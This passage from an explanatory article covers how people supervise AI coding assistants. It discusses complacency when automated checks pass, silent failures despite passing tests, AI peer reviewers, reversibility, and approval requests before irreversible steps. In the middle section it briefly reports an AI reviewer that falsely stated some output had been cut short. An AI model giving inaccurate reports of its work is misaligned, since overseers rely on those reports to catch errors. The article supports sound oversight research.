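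Specific warnings work much better. When the automatic check failed and a comment explained why, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily recognised that the agent's code was faulty. But a check that usually catches errors makes people less suspicious when it finds none. One participant said that when the tests and the check had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct", although the instructions had explained that passing proved little.

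Organisations can make the same mistake. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures in an AI system that ran 4,286 automated tests, all of which passed during most of the silent failures. The most productive way to find these failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The operators made this a weekly half-hour routine, with no coding allowed. The study covers only one system, and it selected failures that the tests had missed, so it can't show how many failures the tests prevented.

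### Relying less on the supervisor

One way to reduce the need for a person to notice errors is to have other AI systems check the work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught different errors, so using several should help. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. The study did not measure false alarms, and each additional reviewer is likely to produce more of them. AI reviewers can also fail without any sign of it. The one in *When Errors Become Narratives* wrongly reported that some output had been cut short.

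Another option is to make errors easier to undo. If a developer can undo a bad change in one hour instead of ten, the chance of error at which a five-minute check breaks even rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 12, so less of the assistant's work needs checking. This doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance, but it works only if somebody notices the error before it does lasting damage.

Driving research suggests further remedies, though their benefits for people using AI assistants are inferred. An assistant could say when an automatic check hasn't run, so that people don't take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. People could also do some of the work themselves from time to time, since returning control to operators helps prevent the decline in monitoring. And an assistant could pause and request approval before taking an irreversible step, much as a Level 3 car issues a takeover request while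 it can still drive safely. This request would help only if the person formed an independent view before approving.
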